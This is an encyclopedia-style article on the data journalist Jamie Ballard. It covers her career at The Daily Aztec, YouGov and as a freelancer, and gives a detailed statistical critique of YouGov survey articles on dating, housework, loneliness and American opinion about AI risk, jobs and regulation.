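# Jamie Ballard, writer and data journalist on American public opinion

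## Career: student newspaper, YouGov and freelance writing

Jamie Ballard is an American journalist who writes about public opinion and everyday life. She worked full-time as a data journalist at the polling company YouGov and is now a freelance writer who still contributes to it. Readers are most likely to see her name on YouGov articles about what share of Americans do or believe something. Many of these articles cover relationships, household life and the COVID-19 pandemic, and later ones also cover artificial intelligence. She also writes for magazines such as *Cosmopolitan* and *Good Housekeeping*.

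The fullest account of Ballard's career is an alumni profile that San Diego State University published on 2 December 2025. SDSU (2025) wrote it partly as advice for current students, and its account of her motives comes mostly from Ballard herself. Two undated author biographies support the outline of her career, *Jamie Ballard* on Biography.com and *Jamie Ballard* on the site of Ro, an online medical care company. Both connect her with YouGov and *Cosmopolitan*, and Ro names the same university, so all three sources clearly describe the same person.

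### The Daily Aztec

Ballard entered San Diego State University (SDSU) intending to study journalism, and she holds a bachelor's degree in journalism and media studies from the university. She worked at The Daily Aztec, its independent student newspaper, first as a news editor and then for a year as managing editor. She told SDSU that being news editor shaped her approach the most. She wanted to be at every campus protest, and would go to watch and listen even if another reporter had the assignment.

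In spring 2016 the David Horowitz Freedom Center, a conservative activist group, put up posters on campus that named individual students and accused them of allying themselves with terrorists by backing BDS, the campaign for boycotts, divestment and sanctions against Israel. The university's president, Elliot Hirshman, responded by emailing all students to affirm everyone's right to voice political positions. Critics thought he should have condemned the posters. The Daily Aztec reported that protesters surrounded a campus police car with Hirshman inside and demanded an apology.

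Students met Hirshman for several hours the following Monday, and two attendees told The Daily Aztec that they were not entirely satisfied with the meeting. The Jewish Press (2016) credited its account of the meeting to "Jamie Ballard of the Daily Aztec". A year later, the San Diego chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists gave third place in its college news story category to "Hundreds of students protest President Hirshman regarding BDS posters". The Daily Aztec credits the article to Ballard, Will Fritz and Jacob Sisneros.

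The credit Ballard received for the paper's overall success is probably more significant than her third place in a local student contest. The Daily Aztec won 17 awards that evening, including best college newspaper, and its editor-in-chief, Andrew Dyer, attributed most of the success to his predecessor, Sisneros, and to Ballard, according to SDSU's *The Daily Aztec Wins Big at Award Ceremony* (2017). The article, from 2 August 2017, calls her the "former managing editor", so she had left that post by then.

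In the classroom, Ballard studied under Mike Sager, a bestselling author and award-winning reporter. She told SDSU that his interviewing was deeply immersive and unlike anything she had come across before, and that it shaped how she works today. Her next line of work, opinion surveys, used a much less immersive kind of interview, in which respondents answer the same fixed questions on a screen without follow-ups.

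### Data journalist at YouGov

Stephan Shakespeare and Nadhim Zahawi founded YouGov in Britain in May 2000 as an internet-based research company. It sells market research and opinion polling, and publishes articles about its survey results on its website, where Ballard's work for it appears. It expanded into the United States in 2007 by buying Polimetrix, a polling firm in Palo Alto, California. Polimetrix's head, Stanford professor Doug Rivers, is now YouGov's chief scientist.

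Ballard's job at YouGov involved more than writing about other people's data. In her author biography, Ro credits her with several years as a data journalist and with the ability to build surveys, analyse the data and find a story in a complicated dataset. Such biographies are partly promotional, but this one fits her next work, at *Cosmopolitan*, where she ran surveys for her own article. No source gives the date she joined YouGov, but she was writing for the company by 2021, the year in four of the article titles on *Jamie Ballard*, her YouGov author page.

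YouGov gets the figures in those articles by surveying an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually in return for points or small rewards. The panel had about 29 million members worldwide in 2024. For each American survey, YouGov selects members who together should resemble the population being studied, such as all adults or only registered voters. A typical example is the poll behind *Support for Prescription Abortion Medication* (2025), a memo from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation. YouGov surveyed 1,006 registered voters over three days in May 2025, then weighted their answers by traits including age, race, education and past vote.

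Weighting means counting some people's answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose half of all adults are over 50, but only 400 of 1,000 respondents are. Each older respondent then counts as 1.25 people (500 divided by 400) and each younger one as about 0.83 (500 divided by 600). If 70% of the older group and 40% of the younger group answer yes to a question, the raw result is 52% and the weighted result is 55%. Real surveys do this for several traits at once.

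The published percentage comes with a margin of error, a range that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. Pollsters usually state it at 95% confidence, which means that if they drew many samples the same way, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin is roughly 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*. That gives 3.1 percentage points for the 1,006 voters in the ACLU's poll, whose stated margin is about 3.3. YouGov's *Abortion and Roe v. Wade* (2022), a results sheet from a survey of 1,022 adults, has a margin of 3.4 points where the formula gives 3.1. The difference is probably due to weighting, because counting some respondents more heavily than others makes the result less stable. A simple random sample of only about 830 people would have the same 3.4-point margin.

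These margins matter most when someone compares two surveys. In the 2022 survey, 60% of adults wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, and in the ACLU's poll three years later, 57% of registered voters did. This doesn't show that support fell, because the gap is smaller than the two polls' combined margin (a little under five points) and the polls covered different groups. Asking the same question of the same kind of sample twice gives a better comparison. YouGov did so in 2025 and found that 32% of Americans thought abortion should always be legal, without restrictions, up from 27% in August 2024. If both samples had about a thousand people, a five-point rise only just exceeds what chance could produce.

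The margin of error also doesn't cover bias from self-selection. Its formula assumes that respondents were picked at random, but people volunteer for an opt-in panel. Weighting can fix an imbalance in age or past vote, but not a difference that nobody measured, such as whatever makes a person willing to fill in surveys for points. Rewards may also attract people who click through carelessly or misstate their age. Critics raised these problems in 2025 about *The Quiet Revival*, a Bible Society report that used YouGov data to argue that churchgoing had risen sharply among young people in Britain. The British Social Attitudes Survey, among other sources, conflicted with the reported rise.

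In 2017, YouGov's statistical model correctly indicated that no party would win a majority in the British parliament, while most pollsters projected a large Conservative win. That is decent evidence that a well-handled volunteer panel can predict votes. It is weaker evidence for much of what Ballard covered, such as how many Americans want to share a bed with their partner, because there is no election result to check those answers against. On such questions, a large gap between two answers is fairly safe to rely on, but a gap of a few points isn't.

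### The *Cosmopolitan* project

On 24 June 2022, the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a federal constitutional right to abortion. *Cosmopolitan* launched "It's Not Over", a set of stories about the ruling's effects across the country. Ballard, who was working full-time at YouGov, wrote about how Generation Z (people born roughly between 1997 and 2012) responded. She conducted surveys and collected firsthand reactions for the piece. According to SDSU, it is among the work she is proudest of.

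A reporter covering this subject has reason to use both methods. In a survey separate from Ballard's, conducted on the day of the ruling and the day after, YouGov found that 27% of adults wanted abortion to be legal in all cases, 33% wanted it legal in most cases, and 28% wanted it illegal in most cases. Those figures are useful for describing the country, but much less so for describing young people. A sample of 1,022 adults that mirrors the population contains perhaps 140 people aged 18 to 25, and the margin of error for a group that small is more than eight points, before any allowance for weighting. Anyone writing about Generation Z in particular has to survey more of them, and even precise percentages can't explain what the ruling meant to one of them.

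"Data itself can tell really interesting stories," Ballard told SDSU, but she added that readers can find it dry, which is why she thinks it so important to know how to interview people about data. This approach combines Sager's teaching with her work at YouGov. The survey measures how common a reaction is, and the interviews show what it is like to have it and sometimes why people do. Readers tend to remember a vivid interviewee better than a percentage, however, so a writer who picks an untypical one can mislead them despite the survey. SDSU does not report how Ballard chose her interviewees for *Cosmopolitan* or how many people she surveyed, so its profile is good evidence of her method but not of what young Americans thought.

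### Freelance writing

Ballard calls the *Cosmopolitan* work a turning point. She enjoyed data journalism and valued its analytical side, but wanted to try other subjects, voices and formats. When her contract with *Cosmopolitan* ended, she went freelance full-time. SDSU gives the order of these events but not their dates. The move must have come after the June 2022 ruling, and no published source dates it more precisely.

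Her clients since then have included Ro and DatingAdvice.com, and the outlets Ro lists for her include *Allure*, *Glamour* and *The Hollywood Reporter*. For Ro she specialises in sexual health, skincare and mental health, and she regularly works with healthcare providers and mental health professionals to keep the articles accurate. Biography.com's *Jamie Ballard* also lists television, pets, food, shopping and personal finance among her subjects.

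Some of this work differs from newspaper journalism, and Ro introduces her as a "content writer". Ro provides treatment, so it has a commercial interest in what its health articles lead people to do. That is a reason to read her articles for Ro differently from news reports on the same conditions, though it doesn't mean any particular article is inaccurate.

Ballard told SDSU that one of her strengths is a versatile voice, which she adapts to each publication's readers while trying to keep it recognisably hers. She describes freelancing as full-time work that looks different from an ordinary job, and objects to the idea that "freelance" is a polite word for unemployed. She says the variety and flexibility drew her to it. She advises students to pursue subjects that interest them, put their work on LinkedIn and build a small portfolio. She also tells them to keep in touch with people they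 meet, because opportunities often come through them.

Ballard still writes for YouGov, and both author biographies describe her as a regular contributor. Her YouGov author page, which lists 36 articles, still gives her title as "Data Journalist" and has no biography or mention of freelancing. The title probably dates from her staff job and nobody changed it. The university's profile is a more reliable source for her current work because it is dated and based on her own statements. The title on the YouGov page therefore doesn't show whether she wrote a given article as an employee or as an outside contributor. It is reasonable to guess that she wrote articles from 2021 or early 2022 as an employee, while those from late 2025 or after are much more likely to be freelance work.

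## Survey articles on relationships, the pandemic and daily life

The 36 articles on Ballard's YouGov author page are all about ordinary life in the United States, and none is about AI. The page shows no dates, but the articles seem to come from about three months in 2021. The two at the bottom of the list, on household chores, use a poll from 10 March. The two at the top, on dating apps, use one from late May, and iHeart's *What We're Really Looking For On Dating Apps* (2021), a radio station's summary of that poll, appeared on 10 June. If the list runs from newest to oldest, Ballard was publishing nearly three articles a week. A rough sort by subject looks like this:

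| Subject | Articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 11 | Vaccine requirements for college students; wearing masks after the pandemic; nerves about socialising again |
| Couples and dating | 8 | Getting back together with an ex; open relationships; sharing a bed |
| Housework and parenting | 6 | Who does the chores; paid parental leave; Mother's Day gifts |
| Body image | 5 | Americans' feelings about their bodies; partners' looks; personal grooming |
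| Lighter subjects | 5 | What people like on burgers; the favourite character from the sitcom "Friends"; spring planting |

The remaining article is about what people consider sexist.

The list is almost certainly only part of Ballard's output for YouGov. She was already writing for the company by 30 July 2019, the date of *Millennials are the loneliest generation* (Ballard, 2019), which isn't among the 36 articles. It is harder to tell what she has written on these subjects since 2021. YouGov ran another survey on household chores in October 2025, but the resulting article has no confirmed byline, only a contributor line for Carl Bialik. Ballard's coverage of chores in 2021 isn't enough reason to credit her with the later article.

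### From survey question to headline

"Americans support dating apps providing background checks of users" is a useful article to examine closely because YouGov also published the full survey tables. The article began with the news that Match Group, which owns Tinder, was working with a nonprofit called Garbo to let users look up a date's public records for a fee. YouGov (2021) asked 1,260 US adults 13 questions about dating on 27 and 28 May 2021, and the eighth was about these checks.

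Respondents were told that some apps planned to help users run background checks covering arrests, convictions and restraining orders, and were then asked whether apps "should or should not provide this information". The question didn't mention the fee, or that users could look someone up with just a first name and a phone number. Either detail might have reduced support.

Overall, 60% said apps should provide the information and 14% said they should not. Ballard reported both figures but left out the 26% who didn't know. Among people who had an opinion, about four in five were in favour, so the headline is fair. But the share who didn't know suggests that many people hadn't given the idea much thought.

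Articles like this usually compare groups next, but Ballard didn't break this question down. Men and women gave almost the same answers (60% and 61% in favour), but the generations differed. Support was 55% among Millennials, whom YouGov defines as people born from 1982 to 1999, and 66% among Baby Boomers, born from 1946 to 1964. With a little over 420 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of about seven points, so the 11-point gap is probably real. It is also more interesting than the headline, because Millennials used the apps most. Only 34% of them had never used one, compared with 77% of Boomers. The "Americans" in the headline were mostly people whom the policy would not affect, since 58% of all respondents had never used a dating app and only 9% were using one at the time.

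Ballard also left out the next survey question, which asked how comfortable people would be with a potential date seeing their public records. On this question, 49% were comfortable and 35% were uncomfortable. This is the article's most important omission, because checks that protect some users expose the records of others, and people were less keen on having their own records seen. Another unused question, by contrast, would have supported the headline, as 56% said they would feel safer on a date if they could look up the other person's records and only 6% said they would feel less safe.

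Ballard's article for YouGov opened with what dating-app users do before meeting someone, and those figures match the published tables. It reported that 44% of users had searched for a date's social media profiles, 40% had searched the person's name online and 9% had run a background check. Women were more likely than men to search for profiles (51% against 38%) and names (44% against 37%). The survey had only 208 women and 254 men who had used the apps, so a gap of up to about nine points could be due to chance. The 13-point gap on profiles is larger than that, but the article presented the seven-point gap on names in the same way. It also said that 48% of users would want proof that a date had been vaccinated against COVID-19. Readers can't check that figure because the published tables have no column for app users, but it is plausible given that 45% of all adults said the same.

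A methodology note at the end gave the sample size, the number of app users, the dates and the fact that YouGov had weighted the results. It gave no margin of error, which would be about 2.8 points for a simple random sample of this size. The tables include a rule against reporting percentages based on fewer than 50 people. Ballard followed this rule and gave no figures for the 39 members of Generation Z in the sample.

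YouGov based a second article on the same survey. "What are Americans looking for on dating apps?" reported that 54% of users were looking for an exclusive partner, and that men were more likely than women to be looking for casual sex (36% against 14%). This was the article the radio station picked up.

Later polls by other organisations broadly agree with both articles. Pew Research Center (2023) found that a majority of Americans supported requiring background checks for users, which goes further than offering them. SSRS (2026), a survey research firm, found that 58% of people who had used online dating named an exclusive partner as their main reason. This doesn't show a rise from YouGov's 54%, because SSRS asked for one main reason while YouGov let people choose several.

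### Money and housework

Two of the listed articles are about how couples divide money and work, and both have a figure about women in the headline. "Over one-third of coupled women are financially dependent on their partner" used a survey of 19,355 adults that YouGov (2021) ran between 10 and 16 May 2021, of whom 13,987 had a partner. Of the women with partners, 15% said they were entirely dependent on their partner and 20% said they were somewhat dependent, a total of 35%. About a quarter of the men also said they were entirely or somewhat dependent, and leaving this out of the headline makes the women's figure sound more distinctive. The gap between women and men was still around 11 points, far too large to be chance in a sample of this size.

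The gap was similar among parents of children under 18, with 44% of mothers and 32% of fathers saying they were dependent. It almost disappeared among people with full-time jobs, at 24% of women and 23% of men. Ballard described this as what happens when both partners work full-time. The article's figures don't quite support that, because they cover all respondents with full-time jobs, whether or not their partners also worked full-time. They do suggest that much of the difference between men and women comes from who has a full-time job.

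British results make even that less certain. In March, YouGov (2021) had asked 1,231 British adults who were married or living with a partner about the same subject. YouGov reported in a separate British article that about a third of the women were dependent to some degree, much as in the United States, but only 11% of the men were. The gap remained among full-time workers, at 21% for women and 7% for men. The two countries differ mainly in the men's answers, and neither article explains why American men were twice as likely as British men to say they depend on a partner. The two surveys may have worded the question differently.

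The housework article's headline was that six in ten women report doing most or all of the chores at home. YouGov polled 1,775 adults for it on 10 March 2021. Among people who didn't live alone, 20% of women said they did all the chores and 40% said they did most of them, compared with 10% and 16% of men. The headline left out the condition about not living alone, which matters because people who live alone do all the chores by default. Among people living with a partner, 69% of women and 25% of men said they did all or most of the chores. The figures were almost the same for those who also had children at home (70% and 27%).

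These answers are hard to reconcile, and Ballard made good use of that. One in five women said they did everything, but only 3% of men said that someone else in the home did everything. Men were more likely to say that they did about half (39%) or that they helped (29%). Ballard suggested that men may see their contributions as larger than the women they live with do. She was right to present this only as a possibility, because the pollsters didn't interview both members of a couple and so couldn't show whose account was more accurate.

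The poll's timing is a weakness. YouGov collected all the answers in 14 minutes, from 12:10 to 12:24 pm Eastern time on a Wednesday. People who are free to answer a survey then may be at home more than average and do more housework. YouGov weighted the sample by age, gender, education, race and political affiliation, but not by employment, so the weighting may not have corrected for this. The stated margin of error, 3.2 points, doesn't account for it either.

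Other surveys found the same disagreement without the 14-minute window, so the main result is probably sound. In December 2021, AP-NORC (2021), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, reported that 35% of mothers said they did more than their partner on every one of eight household responsibilities. Only 3% of fathers said the same, and they tended to describe the work as equally shared. In YouGov's October 2025 survey, 45% of women living with other people said they did more than their fair share, compared with 25% of men. Those figures can't show whether anything had changed since 2021, because a person can do most of the chores and still consider the arrangement fair.

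Ballard also used the March 2021 poll for an article about favourite and least favourite chores. Laundry was the favourite, at 24%, but it also tied with washing dishes and cleaning the bathroom as the least favourite, at 14% each, according to YouGov. Men were more likely than women to name taking out the trash as their favourite (15% against 3%).

### Loneliness before and during the pandemic

Five of the COVID-19 articles come from a single survey. YouGov (2021) questioned 2,242 adults between 11 and 15 March 2021, a year into the pandemic, and published the results as the "YouGov Personality Study 2021", an overview with four parts. The second part's headline, "Americans are feeling especially lonely during COVID-19", generalised from a large minority. While 35% of people said they had felt lonelier than usual during the pandemic, 9% said less lonely and 50% said there had been no significant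 impact (YouGov, 2021). The share who said they felt lonelier was higher among adults under 35 (45%) and women (40%) than among men (31%).

Ballard began that article with an apparent rise in loneliness. In 2019, 21% of adults said they "always" or "often" felt lonely, and in May 2020, 26% did. She then turned to a 2021 survey, taken almost a year later, which used different answer choices. In that survey, 11% said they felt lonely most days and 4% said they felt lonely all the time. The combined 15% can't be compared with the earlier figures, because "often" could easily include people who feel lonely a few times a week. The evidence that loneliness had grown by 2021 came from people's memory of how they used to feel, which is weaker than asking the same question twice.

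The rest of the study gives a more mixed picture of the pandemic. In *The impact of coronavirus on mental health and relationships*, Ballard (2021) reported on 1 April that 46% of Americans thought the pandemic had harmed their mental health, while 34% saw no effect and 9% saw a positive one. Friendships had suffered, with 43% growing more distant from close friends and 18% growing closer. Couples had done better, with 33% saying they were closer to their partner and 13% more distant. YouGov (2021) found that 43% thought their life as a whole had got worse and 19% thought it had got better. Young people, the age group most likely to feel lonelier, were also especially likely to say their life had got better (29%).

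The 2019 figure in the loneliness article, 21%, seems to come from the survey behind *Millennials are the loneliest generation*. Global Dating Insights' *Latest YouGov Survey Declares Millennials Loneliest Generation* gives the same national result. For that survey, YouGov questioned 1,254 adults from 3 to 5 July 2019 and found that 30% of Millennials always or often felt lonely, compared with 20% of Generation X and 15% of Baby Boomers.

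The headline was true only of those three generations. Lifestyle.INQ's *Millennials are not only tired, they’re also lonely* (2022) noted that the results left out Generation Z and the oldest Americans, probably because of sample size. YouGov's 2021 tables count people born from 2000 onwards as Generation Z, so only 18- and 19-year-olds from that generation could have taken part in an adult survey in 2019. Augusta University's *Which generation is the loneliest?* (2018) reported that a much larger survey had already found Generation Z to be the loneliest. That survey scored over 20,000 adults on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a 20-item questionnaire.

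Ballard's opening line called Millennials "the social media generation", which hints at a cause of their loneliness. She later said that the survey hadn't directly examined why they were lonelier, and cited University of Pennsylvania research that linked using less social media to feeling less lonely. She also reported that 22% of Millennials said they had no friends, and that 70% had at least one best friend. Fox 5 DC's *'The loneliest generation'* put the bleaker figure, the 22%, in its headline.

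## Survey articles on technology and AI since 2023

YouGov has regularly covered AI since 2023, but no confirmed byline, citation or press report identifies Ballard as the author of any of its AI articles. This section therefore attributes the articles and surveys below to YouGov, and they are not evidence of what Ballard wrote or thinks.

### Who wrote the AI articles

The best evidence of who wrote the articles is the contributor line at the foot of most of them. Five articles from 2024 and 2025 name Carl Bialik and Taylor Orth, and one from March 2026 names only Bialik. Such lines list colleagues who helped, so each article probably had another main author. That author could be Ballard, who now freelances for YouGov, or any of its other writers.

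RCR Wireless, a telecoms news site, quoted a YouGov post about AI and jobs and credited it to Ballard's colleague Orth. The post is probably from 2023, because its figure for the share of Americans who wanted the government to regulate AI at work, 50%, matches what YouGov found that July. The Hill's *Americans split on whether they think AI will make job market worse* credited a later jobs poll to YouGov.

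It is much clearer that YouGov itself covered AI. Of 20 technology articles that YouGov listed from roughly 2024 and 2025, eight have AI in the title, though the list names no authors. YouGov was still asking its panel about AI on 5 November 2026, in the one-question poll *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026).

For an article published in March 2025, YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,132 adult citizens from 5 to 7 March and found growing scepticism about AI. For a July 2025 article, YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 adult citizens from 27 to 30 June and reported more concern about extinction and about AI's effects on society. For a March 2026 article on technology in general, YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March.

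### Concern about human extinction

In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In total, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). Respondents had first answered a question about whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then one about whether they supported a pause in some AI development. The pause question mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have made people more worried before they reached the extinction question.

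After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It left out the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions. It also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction and added the option to answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% chose. The total was again 46%, so the preceding questions probably had little effect on the original figure.

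YouGov has since repeated the question several times:

| Survey dates | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | – | – | 36% |
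| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The November 2023 figures come from a one-question poll, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and the latest figures come from a results sheet, YouGov's *AI* (2026). Concern fell ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, to the lowest figure in the series. It then rose, and the July 2025 article highlighted the increase from 37% in March to 43% in June.

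That six-point rise is only just larger than chance could easily produce. Each survey had a margin of error of about 4 points, so at 95% confidence a change between them has to exceed √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. YouGov also rounds its percentages to whole numbers, so the unrounded rise could have been anywhere from about five to about seven points, and a five-point rise would fall below that threshold.

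The 2026 survey makes the rise much more convincing, since its 45% is eight points above the March 2025 figure. Concern averaged 36.5% across the December 2024 and March 2025 surveys, and 44% across the June 2025 and spring 2026 surveys. That gap of 7.5 points is larger than its margin of error of about 4 points, so concern almost certainly rose, but only to about its 2023 level. The July article's comparison of June with March alone was accurate, but it could suggest to readers that concern had reached a new high.

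The differences between the samples probably matter little. Two of the polls covered all adults and the rest covered adult citizens, but both kinds of sample gave 46% in April 2023. YouGov also changed its weighting, adding the 2024 presidential vote and updating its targets for party identification. It weighted its second April 2023 poll to 33% Democrats and 28% Republicans, and its spring 2026 survey to 31% Democrats and 33% Republicans. In the March 2026 article, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end humanity. If the parties differ by about as much over AI, the new targets would move the total by less than half a point.

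The groups most familiar with AI weren't the least worried. In the second April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. Age may explain part of this, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned but only 30% of those 65 or over. In December 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, though they were only 12% of the sample.

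### What "concerned" measures

When a survey asks how concerned people are, their answers reflect both how likely they think an outcome is and how bad it would be. Someone who gives human extinction a 2% chance could reasonably be very concerned about it, while someone who thinks it likely in the distant future might not worry at all. The 45% who were concerned in 2026 therefore did not necessarily all expect AI to end humanity.

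YouGov's second April 2023 poll is the best evidence on this point because it asked about likelihood and concern separately. For AI, 44% called extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about it. For an act of God, the figures were 62% and 42%. The similar totals for AI make it less likely that the concern came mostly from people who thought the risk was remote, though they don't prove that the same people gave both answers.

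The same poll showed that naming a cause makes people more worried. While 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. Nuclear extinction is one kind of extinction, so if the answers tracked probability, the general figure would be at least as high. YouGov described this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it.

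A much larger share of people expressed concern when the question was broader. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 adults about the possibility that AI "could pose a threat to humanity", and 77% were concerned. Such a threat can include harms much less severe than extinction, and it is easier to accept that something "could" happen than that it "will".

An Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026 found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 22% thought the pace was about right and 1% thought it was too slow (YouGov, 2026). People can want AI to slow down because of jobs or deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) without thinking about extinction. A headline about public fear could use either the 77% or the 65%, but neither figure shows how many people expect AI to end humanity.

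Small changes in wording seem to matter less than changes in what the question asks. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of its question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the technology leaders' argument for a pause, and 60% with arguments from both sides. Only about 330 people answered each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points.

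Answers can still be compared over time as long as YouGov keeps asking the same question, and the 2025 rise is a real change in those answers. But the series can't show whether people came to think extinction was more likely or became more worried about a risk they already recognised.

### Jobs

According to the July 2025 article, the share of employed Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. The share had previously risen from 29% in March 2023 to 41% in July 2023 and 43% in March 2024 (YouGov, 2024).

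Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 17-point fall. In the spring 2026 survey, 46% of the 1,100 respondents, or about 500 people, worked full-time or part-time. The margin of error for a group that size is about 6 points, so a change between two surveys has to exceed roughly 8 points to be statistically significant.

A change in the question is harder to rule out, because the article doesn't give the June 2025 wording. YouGov's *AI and Jobs*, which appears to be the results sheet for August 2024, asked workers whether advances in AI would increase or decrease the jobs available in their industry. The spring 2026 survey used almost the same words, and 41% expected a decrease. The wording therefore seems to have been stable before and after the odd result, and most of the drop had reversed within a year.

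Workers' other answers suggest that they did not suddenly become more optimistic in June 2025. The share worried about losing their job, or having their hours or pay cut, was 35%, almost the same as the 34% in August 2024. If far fewer people expected AI to shrink their industry, some of that personal worry should have faded too. The 31% more likely reflects something unusual about that survey than a lasting change in outlook.

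The article was also imprecise about timing. Its introduction implied that the share expecting fewer jobs had fallen since March 2025, like the other changes it described, but the comparison figure was from August 2024. The published results of the March survey, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), include no question about jobs in people's own industries. The article also called personal worry about work "steady" without mentioning that it had dipped to 28% in December 2024.

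Americans are more pessimistic about jobs nationally than about their own. In spring 2026, 64% of all respondents expected AI to reduce the total number of American jobs and 7% expected it to increase them. Among workers, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry and 36% were concerned about their own job, hours or pay. Only 2% of respondents said they had lost work or pay to AI themselves.

### Effects on society and trust

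Most of the surveys also asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative, and how much people trusted AI with certain tasks. The distrust figures below combine "not much" and "not at all".

| Answer | March 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on society will be negative | 42% | 34% | 40% | 47% | 46% |
| Effects on society will be positive | 27% | 35% | 30% | 26% | 31% |
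| Distrust AI to give accurate information | 45% | 40% | 42% | 50% | 45% |
| Distrust AI to make unbiased decisions | 55% | 52% | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| Distrust AI to make ethical decisions | 62% | 58% | 65% | 67% | 64% |

The July 2025 article reported that negative expectations had "steadily increased" from 34% in December 2024 to 47%. That is true from December onwards, but YouGov (2024) had found 42% in March 2024. The rise since March 2024 is five points, which could be due to chance. As with extinction, the starting point makes the change look larger than it does over a longer period.

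Concern about AI was lowest in the December 2024 survey on every line of the table, as well as on extinction and workers' worries about their own jobs. Americans may have been less worried about AI for a while, or YouGov may have happened to draw an unusually relaxed sample. The number of low results doesn't show which explanation is right, because they all come from the same 1,110 people and an unusual sample could have lowered them all at once.

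The July article also listed increases since March in the shares of people very concerned about particular harms. Concern about misleading deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, about dependence on technology from 45% to 50%, about a loss of human creativity and drive from 44% to 49%, and about less face-to-face contact from 41% to 46%. Each of these five-point changes is smaller than the 5.7 points needed to rule out chance. But at least some of the increases were probably real, because the higher levels lasted into spring 2026, when the figures were 63%, 49%, 50% and 47%, respectively.

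In March 2025, 82% of people who used AI tools at least weekly trusted them to provide accurate information, compared with 35% of everyone else. Among weekly users, 56% expected AI to have good effects on society and 17% expected bad ones. By June, those figures were 51% and 27%, which suggests that the growing pessimism extended to regular users.

Positive expectations have moved up and down without a clear trend. They were 36% in late April 2025 (YouGov's *AI Uses*), 26% in June, 32% in August (YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*) and 26% in January 2026 (YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses*).

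They also depend heavily on the answers offered. An Economist/YouGov poll from 6 to 9 March 2026 let people say that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and 27% did (YouGov, 2026). Only 16% expected mostly or entirely positive effects, but 47% still expected mostly or entirely negative ones. Some of the optimism in the other surveys may therefore come from people with mixed feelings who had no better answer to choose.

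The March 2026 technology article covered Americans' views of technologies' effects so far, and AI was rated poorly compared with older inventions. In it, 77% of Americans said computers had been good for society and 61% said the same of smartphones, but only 29% said so of AI, and 43% said AI's effects had been negative. Only social media was rated worse, with 53% calling its effects negative. In December 2024, more people thought AI's effects so far were positive (36%) than negative (28%).

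Support for regulation has grown more consistently. The share wanting AI to be "much more regulated" was 34% in December 2024, 41% in March 2025 and 48% in spring 2026. In the 2026 survey, another 27% wanted somewhat more regulation and only 4% wanted less.

By then, 46% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative, including 24% who expected very negative effects, and 31% expected them to be positive. Men were more likely than women to expect positive effects (39% to 23%), as were people with a college degree compared with those without one (42% to 25%). When asked about their own lives, 31% of Americans expected positive effects and 28% expected negative ones.
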